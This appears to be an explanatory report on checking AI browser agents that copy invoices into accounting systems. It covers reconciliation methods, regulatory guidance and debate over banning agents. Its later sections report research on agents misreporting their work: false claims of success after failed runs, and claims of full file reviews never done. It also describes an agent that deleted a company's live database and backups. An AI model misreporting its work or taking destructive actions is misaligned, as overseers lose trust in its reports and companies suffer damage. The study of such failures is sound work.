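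FEI, an association of finance executives, takes this view in *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* It describes a framework, written by a committee of corporate controllers and chief accounting officers, that concentrates on "what can actually be tested and validated: outcomes" and doesn't try to audit the inside of an AI system. Even the people responsible for a system may be unable to inspect the logic behind its output. COSO, a joint body of five US accounting and auditing associations, gives similar advice in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), which recommends treating AI outputs as claims that need validation.

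The same checks work whether a person, a script or an agent made the entries, so the department doesn't have to redesign them when a vendor changes its model. They also work when the company doesn't know about the agent. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) warns audit committees about "shadow AI", tools that employees use outside approved channels. If an employee installs a browser agent without telling the company, the company's systems have no log of the agent's run, but the department can still check the entries it made.

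Correct records don't prove that the agent did nothing else. If it also sent one supplier's prices to a competitor, all 2,400 values could still be right.

### Six checks on the invoice job

The cheapest check is a record count. It reveals a skipped invoice or a duplicate, but not one of each.

A control total is the sum of one field over the whole batch, calculated separately in each system. If the agent typed 1,234.50 instead of 1,284.50, the total in the accounting system is 50.00 too low. A gap between the totals that equals one whole invoice suggests a skipped or duplicated entry, and a gap divisible by nine suggests two swapped digits, such as 1,248.50 for 1,284.50.

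But the total can't reveal a wrong supplier, or two errors that cancel out, such as one invoice entered 50.00 too low and another 50.00 too high. A separate total for each supplier reveals a wrong supplier, and it also reveals errors that cancel out if they involve different suppliers. Accountants sometimes also add up numbers whose sum has no meaning, such as invoice numbers. This "hash total" will usually reveal a skipped invoice even when a duplicate has brought the count back to 400.

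To compare the portal with the accounting system row by row, someone exports both invoice lists as tables, and a program matches the rows by supplier and invoice number. It then reports invoices that appear in only one list and matched pairs in which any field differs. The program needs a few rules, for example that INV-0457 and 0457 are the same number and that certain suppliers write the day before the month. Both tables have to come from the systems themselves, not from the agent.

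If the portal can export all six fields and the accounting system can import them, the company probably doesn't need a browser agent for this job. But the export is often incomplete. It might contain the supplier, number, date and net amount but leave the due date and tax in a PDF. The program can then check only four fields, and the department needs another way to check the other two.

Three-way matching compares each invoice with the purchase order and the record of what the company received. It is the only one of these comparisons that can catch the supplier's own mistakes, such as billing for 12 boxes after delivering ten. It can also miss errors, because rent and electricity bills usually have no purchase order and companies often accept small price differences to avoid constant queries. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, 1,234.50 would match an order of 1,284.50, a difference of 3.9 per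 cent.

The department can also use double data entry, which checks the agent's version against an independent second one. The second version could come from a person, a different model or a data file that the supplier sends. If a person retypes all 400 invoices, the agent has saved no work, so retyping makes most sense for fields that a program can't compare.

Finally, someone other than the preparer can review the result. Accountants call this separation of duties, and it guards against fraud as well as error. Many accounting systems enforce it by blocking users from approving their own entries. Such a system treats an agent in the employee's session as the employee, so it would also block the agent from approving its own work. But if the approver uses an agent too, the system records two people even though the same model may have done both jobs.

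COSO recommends that whoever configures an AI system should not also approve its output. For the invoice job, the person who wrote the agent's instructions therefore shouldn't sign off the comparison. If those instructions wrongly say that all suppliers put the month first, the wrong date of 4 March will look correct to the person who wrote them.

Separation of duties can also fail when work passes through several systems. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), of the consulting firm PwC, describe a company whose agents close sales, record revenue, buy services and update commissions in four different applications. Each agent's permissions are acceptable within its own application, so every access review passes. After nine months, a manual analysis of profit margins finds 87 deals on which the company paid more in commission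 than it earned. The article doesn't name the company, and the case reads as an illustration, but it shows why a check has to follow the transaction from one system to the next.

The table shows how each of the five comparisons handles the errors from the invoice job, plus two other errors that cause problems for particular checks. The results assume that the portal export is complete and that each invoice has a purchase order. The separate reviewer has no column because what a reviewer catches depends on which of these comparisons they use.

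| Error | Record count | Total of net amounts | Row-by-row comparison | Match with order and receipt | Independent second entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread digit in the amount | No | Yes | Yes | Only above the tolerance | Yes |
| Wrong supplier | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong period | No | No | Only with the right date rule | No | Only if the second reader gets the date right |
| Duplicate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the order is already billed | Yes |
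| Skipped row | Yes | Yes | Yes | Later, as goods without an invoice | Yes |
| Unsaved edit | No | Only for amounts | Yes | Only for amounts above the tolerance | Yes |
| Invented due date | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two wrong amounts that cancel out | No | No | Yes | Only above the tolerance | Yes |
| Supplier's own mistake | No | No | No | Often | No |

### Checking a sample or every row

When a person has to do the comparison, the department may want to check only some of the invoices. Suppose five of the 400 are wrong. If a reviewer draws *n* invoices at random, the chance of missing all five is about (1 − *n*/400)^5. To get that below 5 per cent, the reviewer has to draw 180 invoices, nearly half the batch. A batch with fewer errors would need an even larger sample.

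| Wrong invoices among 400 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|
| 40 | 28 |
| 20 | 55 |
| 5 | 180 |
| 1 | 380 |

A sample can also reveal that a batch contains wrong invoices without finding all of them. On average, a sample of 180 contains 2.25 of the five, so more than half would remain if the reviewer corrected only those. Sampling is useful for deciding whether a batch needs a full check, but it is a poor way to correct the batch. These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample.

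At 20 seconds per invoice, a person needs an hour to check 180 invoices and two hours and 13 minutes to check all 400. A program can compare all 2,400 pairs of values in less than a second, and then a person only has to look at the differences. Most of the work is setting up the program. If that takes 16 hours, the program starts saving time after about eight monthly batches, or sooner if it also prevents a wrong payment. Sampling is therefore mainly for invoices that a program can't compare, such as poor scans.

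### How many errors remain after two checks

A simple formula estimates how many wrong values are left after two checks:

errors left = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂)

Here *N* is the number of fields, *p* is the error rate, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the shares of errors that the two checks catch. With 2,400 fields and the 0.2 per cent error rate assumed earlier, the agent makes 4.8 errors per batch. If a row-by-row comparison catches 90 per cent of them, 0.48 remain. If a separate reviewer then catches 80 per cent of those, 0.096 remain, or about one wrong value in every ten batches.

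The multiplication is valid only if the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors that the comparison missed, which may not be true. Suppose the comparison program reads 03/04 as 4 March, as the agent did, and all the errors it misses are of this kind. A reviewer who also puts the month first will catch none of them, so 0.48 remain instead of 0.096. The reviewer may still catch 80 per cent of errors in general, but the program has already found most of those.

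The clinical data-entry studies described earlier suggest that shared blind spots are common. Two typists can both read a badly written 7 as a 1, for example. People who entered data once got 0.29 per cent of fields wrong on average. If two people made mistakes independently at that rate, they would both get the same field wrong only 0.0008 per cent of the time. Yet the average error rate for double entry was 0.14 per cent, more than 150 times higher. The two averages come from different sets of studies, and some errors arise when a person wrongly resolves a difference between the two entries, but such a large gap is hard to explain if the mistakes were independent.

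Two runs of the same model probably share even more mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence, even if that check is weaker overall. If matching against purchase orders catches half of the errors that the comparison missed, 0.24 errors per batch remain, which is better than the result of a second careful reading that catches none of them.

### Nightly checks and the monthly close

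A nightly check finds the same errors as one at the month-end close, but it finds them before they do as much damage. Suppose the agent misreads the dates on invoices from a supplier that sends two each working day. A nightly comparison with the right date rule catches the problem after two invoices, while a month-end check would catch it after 40 in a month with 20 working days. If the company pays suppliers every Friday, the nightly check also leaves time to correct most wrong amounts before payment.

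In an example from COSO, an accounting team used AI to record expected costs before the bills arrived, based on each supplier's past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model didn't account for the change and failed to record that month's cost. The team found the error only at the close, when it compared the month's costs with what it expected. The error delayed the close and contributed to a correction the following month. The team then added an alert for changes in billing patterns.

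Nightly checks need a fixed cut-off time. If an invoice arrives in the portal at 18:00 and the agent starts work at 08:00 the next morning, a comparison at midnight will report it as missing. With a few false alarms like this every night, staff would learn to ignore the reports.

### Comparing the database before and after

The developers of a test website can check more than an accounts department can, because they control the database behind the site. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used this access in *Fara-1.5* to select training examples for a family of Microsoft browser agents. They built six imitation websites, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. For tasks that change data, their software copies the database before and after the run and lists every row that differs. A model then judges whether the differences match the task "and nothing else".

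An agent with inherited permissions can change records outside its task. A comparison of invoice exports would show 400 correct invoices even if the agent had also changed a supplier's bank details or renamed a user account. A comparison of the whole database would show the extra change, but the judge would still need the invoice to see that 1,234.50 is the wrong amount.

Awadallah and colleagues could check the database only on their own websites. On live sites, they used a model that scores the run step by step. A company that rents online accounting software usually has no access to the database either. It can approximate the method by exporting the supplier list, bank details and user accounts, as well as the invoices, before and after the run and comparing them. If colleagues use the system during the run, their changes will also appear, so someone has to separate them from the agent's.

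### Right numbers in the wrong place

Checking only whether a number appears in the source can let a wrong entry through. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) call this error "right number, wrong account" in *NumTrace*. They asked three agents 540 questions about US company filings and tested each number in the answers in three ways. The value test checks whether the digits and arithmetic match the source. The binding test checks whether the number belongs to the company, item, period and unit stated in the answer. The support test checks whether the answer cites an authoritative source that supports both the number and those details.

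In one case, GPT-6 Astra had to find how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held. It answered 256, a real figure from a filing, but that was the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. Depending on the agent, 67.5 to 81.8 per cent of the numbers that failed at least one of the three tests had passed the value test but failed the binding test.

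Zhu and colleagues chose filings in which the meaning of a number depends on rules that aren't printed beside it, so the share would probably be lower for clearly labelled invoices. The agents could also make only six searches per question, and a separate trial suggested that this limit often leaves some evidence unfound. Their category also includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. But the invoice job can produce similar errors, such as a real amount entered under a similarly named supplier or the total with tax entered in the net box. The comparison program must therefore match each value by supplier, invoice number and field. If it only checks that 1,284.50 appears somewhere in the portal, it will miss these errors.

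In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 190 wrong answers by financial agents. In 145 of them, the evidence was missing, wrong or didn't support the answer. Another 32 used a wrong definition or method, and only two came from errors in arithmetic or accounting logic. Recalculating the agent's sums would have caught almost none of these errors. A model classified the answers and no person validated the results, but even if many classifications were wrong, arithmetic would still be a small part of the problem.

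Guan and colleagues then built a checker with five tests like those auditors apply to accounts, such as whether an item belongs to the right period. A model extracts the figures and their context, then fixed rules determine the result. The checker accepts an answer only if every relevant test passes, rejects it if there is a violation, and abstains if the evidence is insufficient.

When the checker could compare answers with figures that companies had officially filed in machine-readable form, 99.8 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct. On a dataset with more complex questions, 76.7 per cent were correct, compared with 56.4 per cent for a model that judged the answers directly. Because the datasets differ in difficulty, the better reference data may explain only part of the difference between 99.8 and 76.7 per cent. The result gives the accounts department a reason to prefer a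 data file from the supplier to another reading of the PDF.

### A validator that passed everything

The option to abstain is important because a check that receives no evidence may otherwise report a pass. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, studied an AI auditing system with this fault. The system never sent its validator the related documents it was supposed to compare, such as invoices and purchase orders, and the validator reported "pass" every time.

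The test used sets of documents from 120 fictional companies. The researchers planted one error, such as a wrong total, quantity or supplier detail, in 100 of the sets. They ran the system on these 100 sets and on clean versions of all 120, and it reported no errors in any of the 220 runs. They also added their own monitors to look for unusual patterns in how the system worked, but the monitors' results were indistinguishable for faulty and clean documents.

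One of these monitors had the opposite problem and raised an alarm on every run. It compared the number of documents expected with the number processed, but ten hidden files created by Apple's operating system were counted as documents in the test data. A simple invoice count could fail in the same way if the portal's total includes cancelled invoices.

Boston and colleagues chose this system because they knew it was badly connected, so the experiment doesn't show how often such faults occur. It does show that a long series of passes is no evidence that a check works, since an accounts department with this validator would have seen it pass every month.

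The remedy is to plant known errors and count how many the check finds. The department could create a test company in its accounting system, enter a batch with a few errors of each type and run the whole comparison, including the exports. Testing only the comparison step with prepared files wouldn't have revealed the fault in Boston and colleagues' system, because the documents never reached the validator. The batch should also contain many correct invoices, to reveal false alarms.

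The result gives an estimate of *d* for the formula above, but a small test makes that estimate imprecise. A check that catches only 86 per cent of errors still has about a 5 per cent chance of finding all 20 planted errors. To be similarly confident that the check catches at least 95 per cent, the department would have to plant 59 errors and the check would have to find them all. These numbers apply only to errors like the planted ones, so a test without ambiguous dates doesn't measure how well the check catches errors in them.

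One planted error, such as a test invoice with a known mismatch, can also stay in the records permanently. If the nightly list doesn't include it, the check has stopped working. COSO says that monitoring systems need monitoring themselves, and recommends occasionally repeating some reconciliations by hand.

### Duties for financial reporting

For companies listed in the United States, such checks are partly a legal matter. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires management to assess each year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting are effective. These controls are the procedures that give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls.

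A company's controls have a serious failing, called a material weakness, when there is a reasonable possibility that they will miss an error large enough to matter to investors. The law doesn't require every invoice to be right, and a single misread digit worth 50.00 won't matter to investors. But it might matter to them if an agent enters most of the company's invoices and the validator passes everything.

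US regulators have so far applied these existing duties to AI instead of writing detailed new rules. Ho reports in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* that a deputy chief accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in June 2026 that the technology was changing too quickly for prescriptive guidance. The official pointed companies to COSO's framework and the SEC's existing guidance, and suggested that reminders might follow.

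On 3 December, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Its central point, according to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), is that management remains responsible for accurate accounts and effective controls, and can't shift that responsibility to a technology vendor. A listed company therefore can't excuse a wrong ledger by pointing to the agent's claim that it had completed the task.

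The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of listed companies, is at an earlier stage. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026) lists a research project on what the board may need to do about the growing use of technology by auditors and companies. In October, the American Institute of CPAs, a professional body, advised auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its accounts (Bacudo, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, 2026). More detailed advice on judging the evidence from such companies is still to come.

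COSO's 2026 guidance is the most specific of these documents, but it isn't a rule. According to KPMG (2026), COSO's main framework sets authoritative expectations, and the guidance helps companies apply them. The guidance also doesn't fully support the view that only the final records matter. The accounting firm EY interprets it as requiring evidence of how AI shapes judgements, "not just validation of final outputs".

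Under the guidance, how much evidence a company needs depends on how it uses the AI. If AI matches entries to their supporting documents and management approves them from the AI's output alone, management is relying on the AI and has to document the instructions, settings and model version, explain how it chose any samples, and keep evidence of how it resolved exceptions. If a responsible person repeats the match for all items or a sample, the company may need less evidence about the AI.

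This distinction is a reason to check the records, at least for a job as simple as copying invoices. If ordinary software compares the two exports and a person resolves the differences, the department doesn't need to rely on the agent's account of its own work. It should still keep both exports, the list of differences and the name of the person who resolved each one, so that an auditor can repeat the comparison the following January.

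## The case for keeping agents out of signed-in business systems

The nightly comparison can check a field only if a second record contains it. If the portal's export leaves the due date and tax in a scanned PDF, someone has to read the scan again to check them. Until then, a due date the agent invented could get past the form, a hurried approval, the action reviewer and the nightly comparison.

Some security advisers would keep agents out of signed-in business systems for now. They argue that no current check reliably catches wrong entries that look plausible, so an agent shouldn't have an employee's full access to the systems that hold the company's authoritative data. They accept that work will be slower as a result.

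Their premise is too strong for some versions of the invoice job. If both systems can export all six fields, ordinary software with the right date rule will find nearly every wrong value. The premise is most convincing for scans, where the agent's reading may be the only digital copy of the source.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025, Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, published a note titled *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* quotes the note's three analysts as telling security chiefs to "block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future".

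Most of their reasons concern security. An AI browser may send the contents of open tabs to its vendor's servers, and hostile web pages can misdirect an agent. But the note also covers ordinary mistakes. According to Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025), the analysts imagine agents with access to a company's purchasing tools filling in forms incorrectly or ordering the wrong office supplies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* quotes their warning that "erroneous actions by AI agents will remain a concern", and adds that companies with a low tolerance for risk may need to keep the block longer.

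As an alternative to blocking, Gartner suggested assessing the AI service behind a browser and deciding whether its security is good enough. Will Tran of Spin.AI, a security vendor, told TechNewsWorld that this is "extremely challenging" because vendors won't let customers inspect their models. Even a thorough security assessment wouldn't measure how often the agent makes data-entry errors, such as typing 1,234.50 instead of 1,284.50.

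Gartner doesn't appear to have withdrawn the advice, and Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser*, which promotes the company's own secure browser, still cites it. But Gartner's later guidance on agents in general is less absolute. In a May press release, Gartner (2026) criticises companies that treat agents as "either locked down or fully trusted", and sorts agents into four levels:

1. **Observe:** the agent can only read defined sources, and only the user who asked sees the result.
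2. **Advise:** the agent drafts or proposes actions but can't write to any system. A person reviews its work and carries out the actions.
3. **Act with approval:** the agent can write data, but only after a person approves each action.
4. **Act autonomously:** the agent works within set limits, and people review exceptions, logs and overall results.

The release doesn't mention browsers, so a company could follow both pieces of advice by blocking AI browsers and using agents at the lower levels through other tools. A browser agent in an employee's session fits the scheme badly because the login lets it write even when the employee asks it only to observe.

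Gartner also predicts that 40 per cent of enterprises will demote or retire autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident. In the release, Gartner doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure.

### Four restrictions short of a ban

A company can restrict browser agents instead of giving them up altogether, though it loses some of their convenience. The table shows how four such restrictions would apply to the invoice job.

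| Restriction | What happens to the 400 invoices | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent reads the portal and lists the values in a spreadsheet | Unsaved edits, double saves, and changes to payments or bank details | Misread digits, skipped rows, wrong or invented dates |
| Drafts | The agent prepares each entry and the employee submits it | Any entry that no person has submitted | Every error that the employee overlooks, and every skipped row |
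| Test copy | The agent fills in a copy of the accounting system | Any damage to the live system during the run | Errors that nobody finds before transferring the entries |
| Programmed connection | A program copies each field from one system to the other | Misread digits, text in the wrong box, unsaved edits | A wrong rule in the program, which affects every invoice it covers |

Read-only access works only if the account itself has no permission to change data. Someone also has to move the values from the spreadsheet into the accounting system. Importing them takes minutes but also copies the wrong 1,234.50, while typing them in takes hours and adds the employee's own mistakes.

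The company could also have the employee type the invoices and a read-only agent compare the finished entries with the portal. A misreading by the agent would then usually cause a false alarm instead of a wrong entry. At the average rate for single entry, the employee would make 7.0 errors in 2,400 fields. If the agent caught 90 per cent of them, 0.7 would remain. This saves no typing, so it is better suited to companies that want more accuracy than to those that want to save time.

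A draft can be a proposal that the employee enters, as at Gartner's second level, where the agent has no write access. It can also be an entry that the agent saves in the live system through a draft-only account, which is closer to the third level. In both cases, Gartner warns that a proposal can "anchor judgment". An employee who sees 1,234.50 already filled in may accept it more readily than one who has to read the amount from the invoice.

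With a test copy, the department can run all its comparisons before anything reaches the real accounts. It should then export the corrected entries and import them into the live system, because an agent repeating the job there could make new mistakes that nobody had checked. The copy needs an up-to-date supplier list and must not be connected to the bank.

The programmed connection uses an API. The portal sends a labelled value, such as "net_amount: 1284.50", and the program writes it to the matching field in the accounting system, so no model has to read a screen. The accounting system typically returns the saved record or an error, which the program can check immediately. Many APIs also accept a unique key with each request, so resending a request after a slow reply doesn't create a duplicate.

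A model can help write this program, and a person can test the code for mistakes on 20 invoices before running it on 400. A browser agent, by contrast, can make a new mistake with each of the 2,400 values. If the program swaps the net and total amounts, every invoice with tax will be wrong, so checking any one of them will reveal the error. This advantage disappears if a model reads each invoice itself and uses the API only to submit the values. The bigger obstacle is that many small suppliers' portals have no API.

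### What the incident record leaves out

Agents have already damaged companies, though mostly in more visible ways. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected cases for Cyera, which sells data-security products. They started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, from sources such as the AI Incident Database, the security press and practitioners' accounts. Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned and grouped the reports, and people reviewed the results.

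This left 344 verified cases relevant to companies. In 188 of them, an AI system caused harm in a company's live systems without any attacker. The article also lists 137 cases of "real-world damage", including 65 deletions, 30 service disruptions, 23 hidden integrity failures and 19 cases of financial harm. Hidden integrity failures, the category closest to a wrong invoice, are damage that nobody sees immediately, such as invented records that pass for real data.

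These counts are approximate. A chart in the same article shows 29 hidden failures instead of 23, and the three main categories add up to 218 cases instead of 188. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but the article doesn't explain the difference.

The collection also over-represents dramatic failures. In April 2026, a programming agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, deleted the company's live database and then its backups within seconds. A business quickly notices a missing database, but a wrong invoice becomes a public incident only if someone finds it, traces it to an agent and tells people outside the company. Tracing the error is hard when the ledger names only the employee, and the company has little reason to disclose it after correcting the entry.

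Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that failures leaving no trace are "almost certainly undercounted", and the undercount could be large. If half of all deletions became public but only one in 100 hidden failures did, Halamish and Tokarev's counts would correspond to 130 deletions and 2,300 hidden failures. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Surveys also suggest that companies experience far more trouble than they make public. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (University of Georgia) summarises a survey by the communications company Sinch, in which 74 per cent of 2,527 senior decision-makers said their organisation had withdrawn a customer-facing AI agent. In 16 per cent of cases, one reason was that the company couldn't work out what had gone wrong. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most UK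 firms have had an agent incident that affected their business or customers. However, "gone rogue" could cover anything from a rude reply to a deleted database, and neither survey measures wrong entries in accounts.

Cyera's researchers don't recommend keeping agents out. They think a useful agent needs deep access to company systems, and they propose controls such as approval for irreversible actions, spending limits and full logs. They also want an agent to have no more rights than the person it works for. A browser agent in an employee's session already meets that condition, but it could still make all seven errors in the invoice job.

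### A false diagnosis in a patient's record

One well-documented case shows how an error can surface far from where it began. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London patient in their twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. The next day, a nurse at a routine blood test questioned the diabetes diagnosis, and the two looked through the patient's records together.

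One of the summaries written by Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, listed chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, with medicines and doses. The patient had none of these conditions and had gone to hospital around that time with severe tonsillitis. The summary also gave the address of a "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

A staff member noticed the mistake before the letter went out but, according to a National Health Service (NHS) representative, was distracted and saved the original summary instead of the corrected one. The representative called this a one-off human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

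In the Annie case, the reviewer found the error, but the wrong version still entered the record. Although Annie summarises documents and isn't a browser agent, the same failure could occur when a person submits a browser agent's draft. An employee who corrects an agent's draft invoice should therefore reopen the saved entry to check it, just as the agent should after its own edits.

### Whether a person would do better

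People make serious data-entry errors without AI. In March 2025, NHS North East London's *Action Required* (2025) told local doctors that 5,261 people across the country had not received invitations to one or more screening programmes, including some for cancer. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS patient screening invitations* (2025), doctors' practices had omitted or wrongly entered important data when these patients registered.

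Digital Health News' *More than 5,000 vital NHS screenings missed due to IT oversight* reports that the problem was discovered in 2024, after a few patients told their doctors they hadn't been invited to screening. The case resembles a skipped invoice, because a missing record triggers no warning and the first person to notice is the one expecting something.

A ban could increase the number of errors. At the rates used earlier, an employee would enter 7.0 wrong values per batch and the agent 4.8, so returning the job to the employee would add about two wrong values per batch. But the agent's rate is an assumption. Agents now score above the human reference on some desktop tests, but Hale (2026), in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, reports a less favourable result for work on the web. Neither result measures how accurately an agent copies invoices.

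The department could measure the agent's error rate itself by having the agent enter a past month's 400 invoices, already checked, in a test copy of the system and counting the differences. If the agent got all 2,400 values right, its error rate would probably be below 0.125 per cent, because an agent with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of a perfect batch. That would be lower than the average for single entry by a person. The calculation assumes independent errors, so a supplier with an unfamiliar date format could still cause repeated errors the following month.

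Even a good result would address only part of the case for exclusion. An agent that copies more accurately than the employee can still change something outside its task. The employee also learns what is in the invoices by typing them, so they may notice that a supplier has doubled its prices, and they can answer the accountant's questions weeks later.

### Agents that the company doesn't know about

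Critics of a ban also doubt that employees will obey it. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are "rarely sustainable long-term strategies". Gartner itself warned in May that excessive restrictions on simple agents lead staff to build their own without approval.

Dashlane's *Misplaced Trust* finds that employees are already giving agents access to their work accounts, often without the IT department's knowledge. The report draws on a survey of 3,000 office workers and 800 IT and security leaders in the United States, Britain and France. Dashlane sells a password manager for businesses, so it benefits if companies worry about such access.

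Another security vendor, Cyberhaven, looked at installed software instead of asking people. Briefly's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner* reports Cyberhaven's finding that 27.7 per cent of organisations had at least one user with OpenAI's Atlas browser weeks after its release. In some companies, up to 10 per cent of employees were actively using it. But an installed browser doesn't prove that anyone let an agent work in a company account. Neither vendor's finding shows that bans cause hidden use, because that would require a comparison between companies with and without a ban.

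The claim that a ban is hard to enforce has better support. Seraphic Security's *Why Focus on Securing Browsers Not Forcing Secure Browsers* quotes an October 2025 Gartner report, which found that most organisations have never managed to impose a single browser on their staff. Palo Alto Networks considers Comet and Atlas fairly easy to block but Chrome much harder, because so many people already depend on it.

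A company can control which extensions run on its own computers, and it can often set the accounting system to accept logins only from those computers. The login restriction matters because employees may try an agent at home first. Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, told TechNewsWorld that such habits then spread to work through personal devices and synchronised browsers.

An employee who gets around these controls and uses an agent for the 400 invoices has a reason to hide it. When the accountant asks about a strange date, the employee may call it a typing mistake and correct that one entry, and nobody will look for the other 39 invoices on which the agent misread the same supplier's dates. A company with a ban is more likely to learn about unapproved use if employees can report it without punishment. It can also make such use less tempting by offering a permitted way to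 avoid the typing, such as a file import or a read-only agent.

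## Whether a failing run gives itself away

How closely the accounts department has to watch a permitted agent depends on whether the agent reports its own failures. If its completion claim reliably listed the invoices it had skipped or couldn't read, the employee could wait for that list and check only those entries. Confirmation prompts or an action reviewer would then be enough supervision for most jobs. But if failed runs end the same way as successful ones, someone has to look for errors even when nothing seems wrong. That would favour comparing the records, or barring the agent from jobs where there are no records to compare.

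Even when the agent doesn't report a problem, the trace may contain signs of one, such as repeated attempts at the same step. Software or a person could use those signs to decide which runs to check.

### What an agent claims after it fails

In August 2026, Kumar and colleagues tested both possibilities on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified. Their agent used Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus in three roles, to check whether a task was possible, to plan it and to carry it out. It scored 82.9 on average, more than ten points above the human reference, and fully completed 290 tasks.

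The agent ended 64 of the 71 failed runs by claiming success. Six others reached the 100-step limit, and a content filter at the model's provider stopped the remaining one. The agent could declare failure by calling a function named "fail", but it never did in about 9,100 calls to the model. In 61 of the 64 false claims, it mentioned no obstacle.

The agent's claims of success were correct in 267 of 331 cases (81 per cent). The rate was 88 per cent for claims made after ten steps or fewer, but only 41 per cent for those made after more than 50. An employee who trusted every claim would be most likely to be misled on the longest runs.

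The agent's instructions may explain some of the unreported failures. They reserved "fail" for unrecoverable errors, such as a lost connection, and told the agent not to question the first check's verdict that the task was possible. But another passage told it to call "fail" as soon as it thought a task was impossible. The first check wrongly approved seven impossible tasks. In four of these, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task couldn't be done, then deferred to the check and claimed success. Clearer instructions might have prevented those four false claims, but there were 60 others.

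A much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, declared failure 142 times on the same tasks. It solved only 113 of the tasks, and fewer than half of its claims of success were correct. Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability improved the work but stopped agents from reporting trouble. Comparing two agents that run in different software isn't enough to establish that trend, but it does show that a company can't assume a better agent will be more likely to report its failures.

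The stronger agent's written reasoning was more revealing than its claims. Kumar and colleagues searched it for 16 phrases that suggest difficulty or a change of plan, such as "not working" and "try again". At least one appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs (83 per cent). In one of these runs, the agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and later reported that it was done. This fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that most failed runs contain evidence of the error before they end.

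But the same phrases appeared in 131 of the 290 successful runs (45 per cent), because an agent that hits a problem often solves it. Checking every run with such a phrase would mean opening 190 runs to find 59 failures. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long on average, which gave these phrases more opportunities to appear.

### Claims about work that never happened

A skipped invoice raises the simpler question of whether the agent did the work it reports. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* with a benchmark called OverclaimBench. They asked agents to review between 100 and 519 files and write a short report that included how they had scoped the review. The five jobs included a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and planning from a software team's backlog. Each commercial model could hold all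 the files for a job in its working memory at once.

Twelve models completed 1,140 runs. A file counted as opened if even one line found in no other file had reached the agent. By this lenient measure, the agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of runs. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 52.8 per cent falsely claimed a full review, 27.5 per cent did not mention the gap, and the rest disclosed it. In total, 80.4 per cent of these reports were misleading.

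| Model | Runs that opened every file | Incomplete runs that falsely claimed a full review | Incomplete runs with any misleading report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64.0% | 82.7% |
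| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 62.7% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 57.6% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56.4% | 96.2% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Other reports were literally true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them. An invoice agent could similarly report that it had "processed all 400 invoices" after listing 400 and entering 399.

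The researchers had also planted defects in the files, such as a switched-off fraud alarm. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of these defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but their reports were still useful because readers knew that the review was incomplete and where to look.

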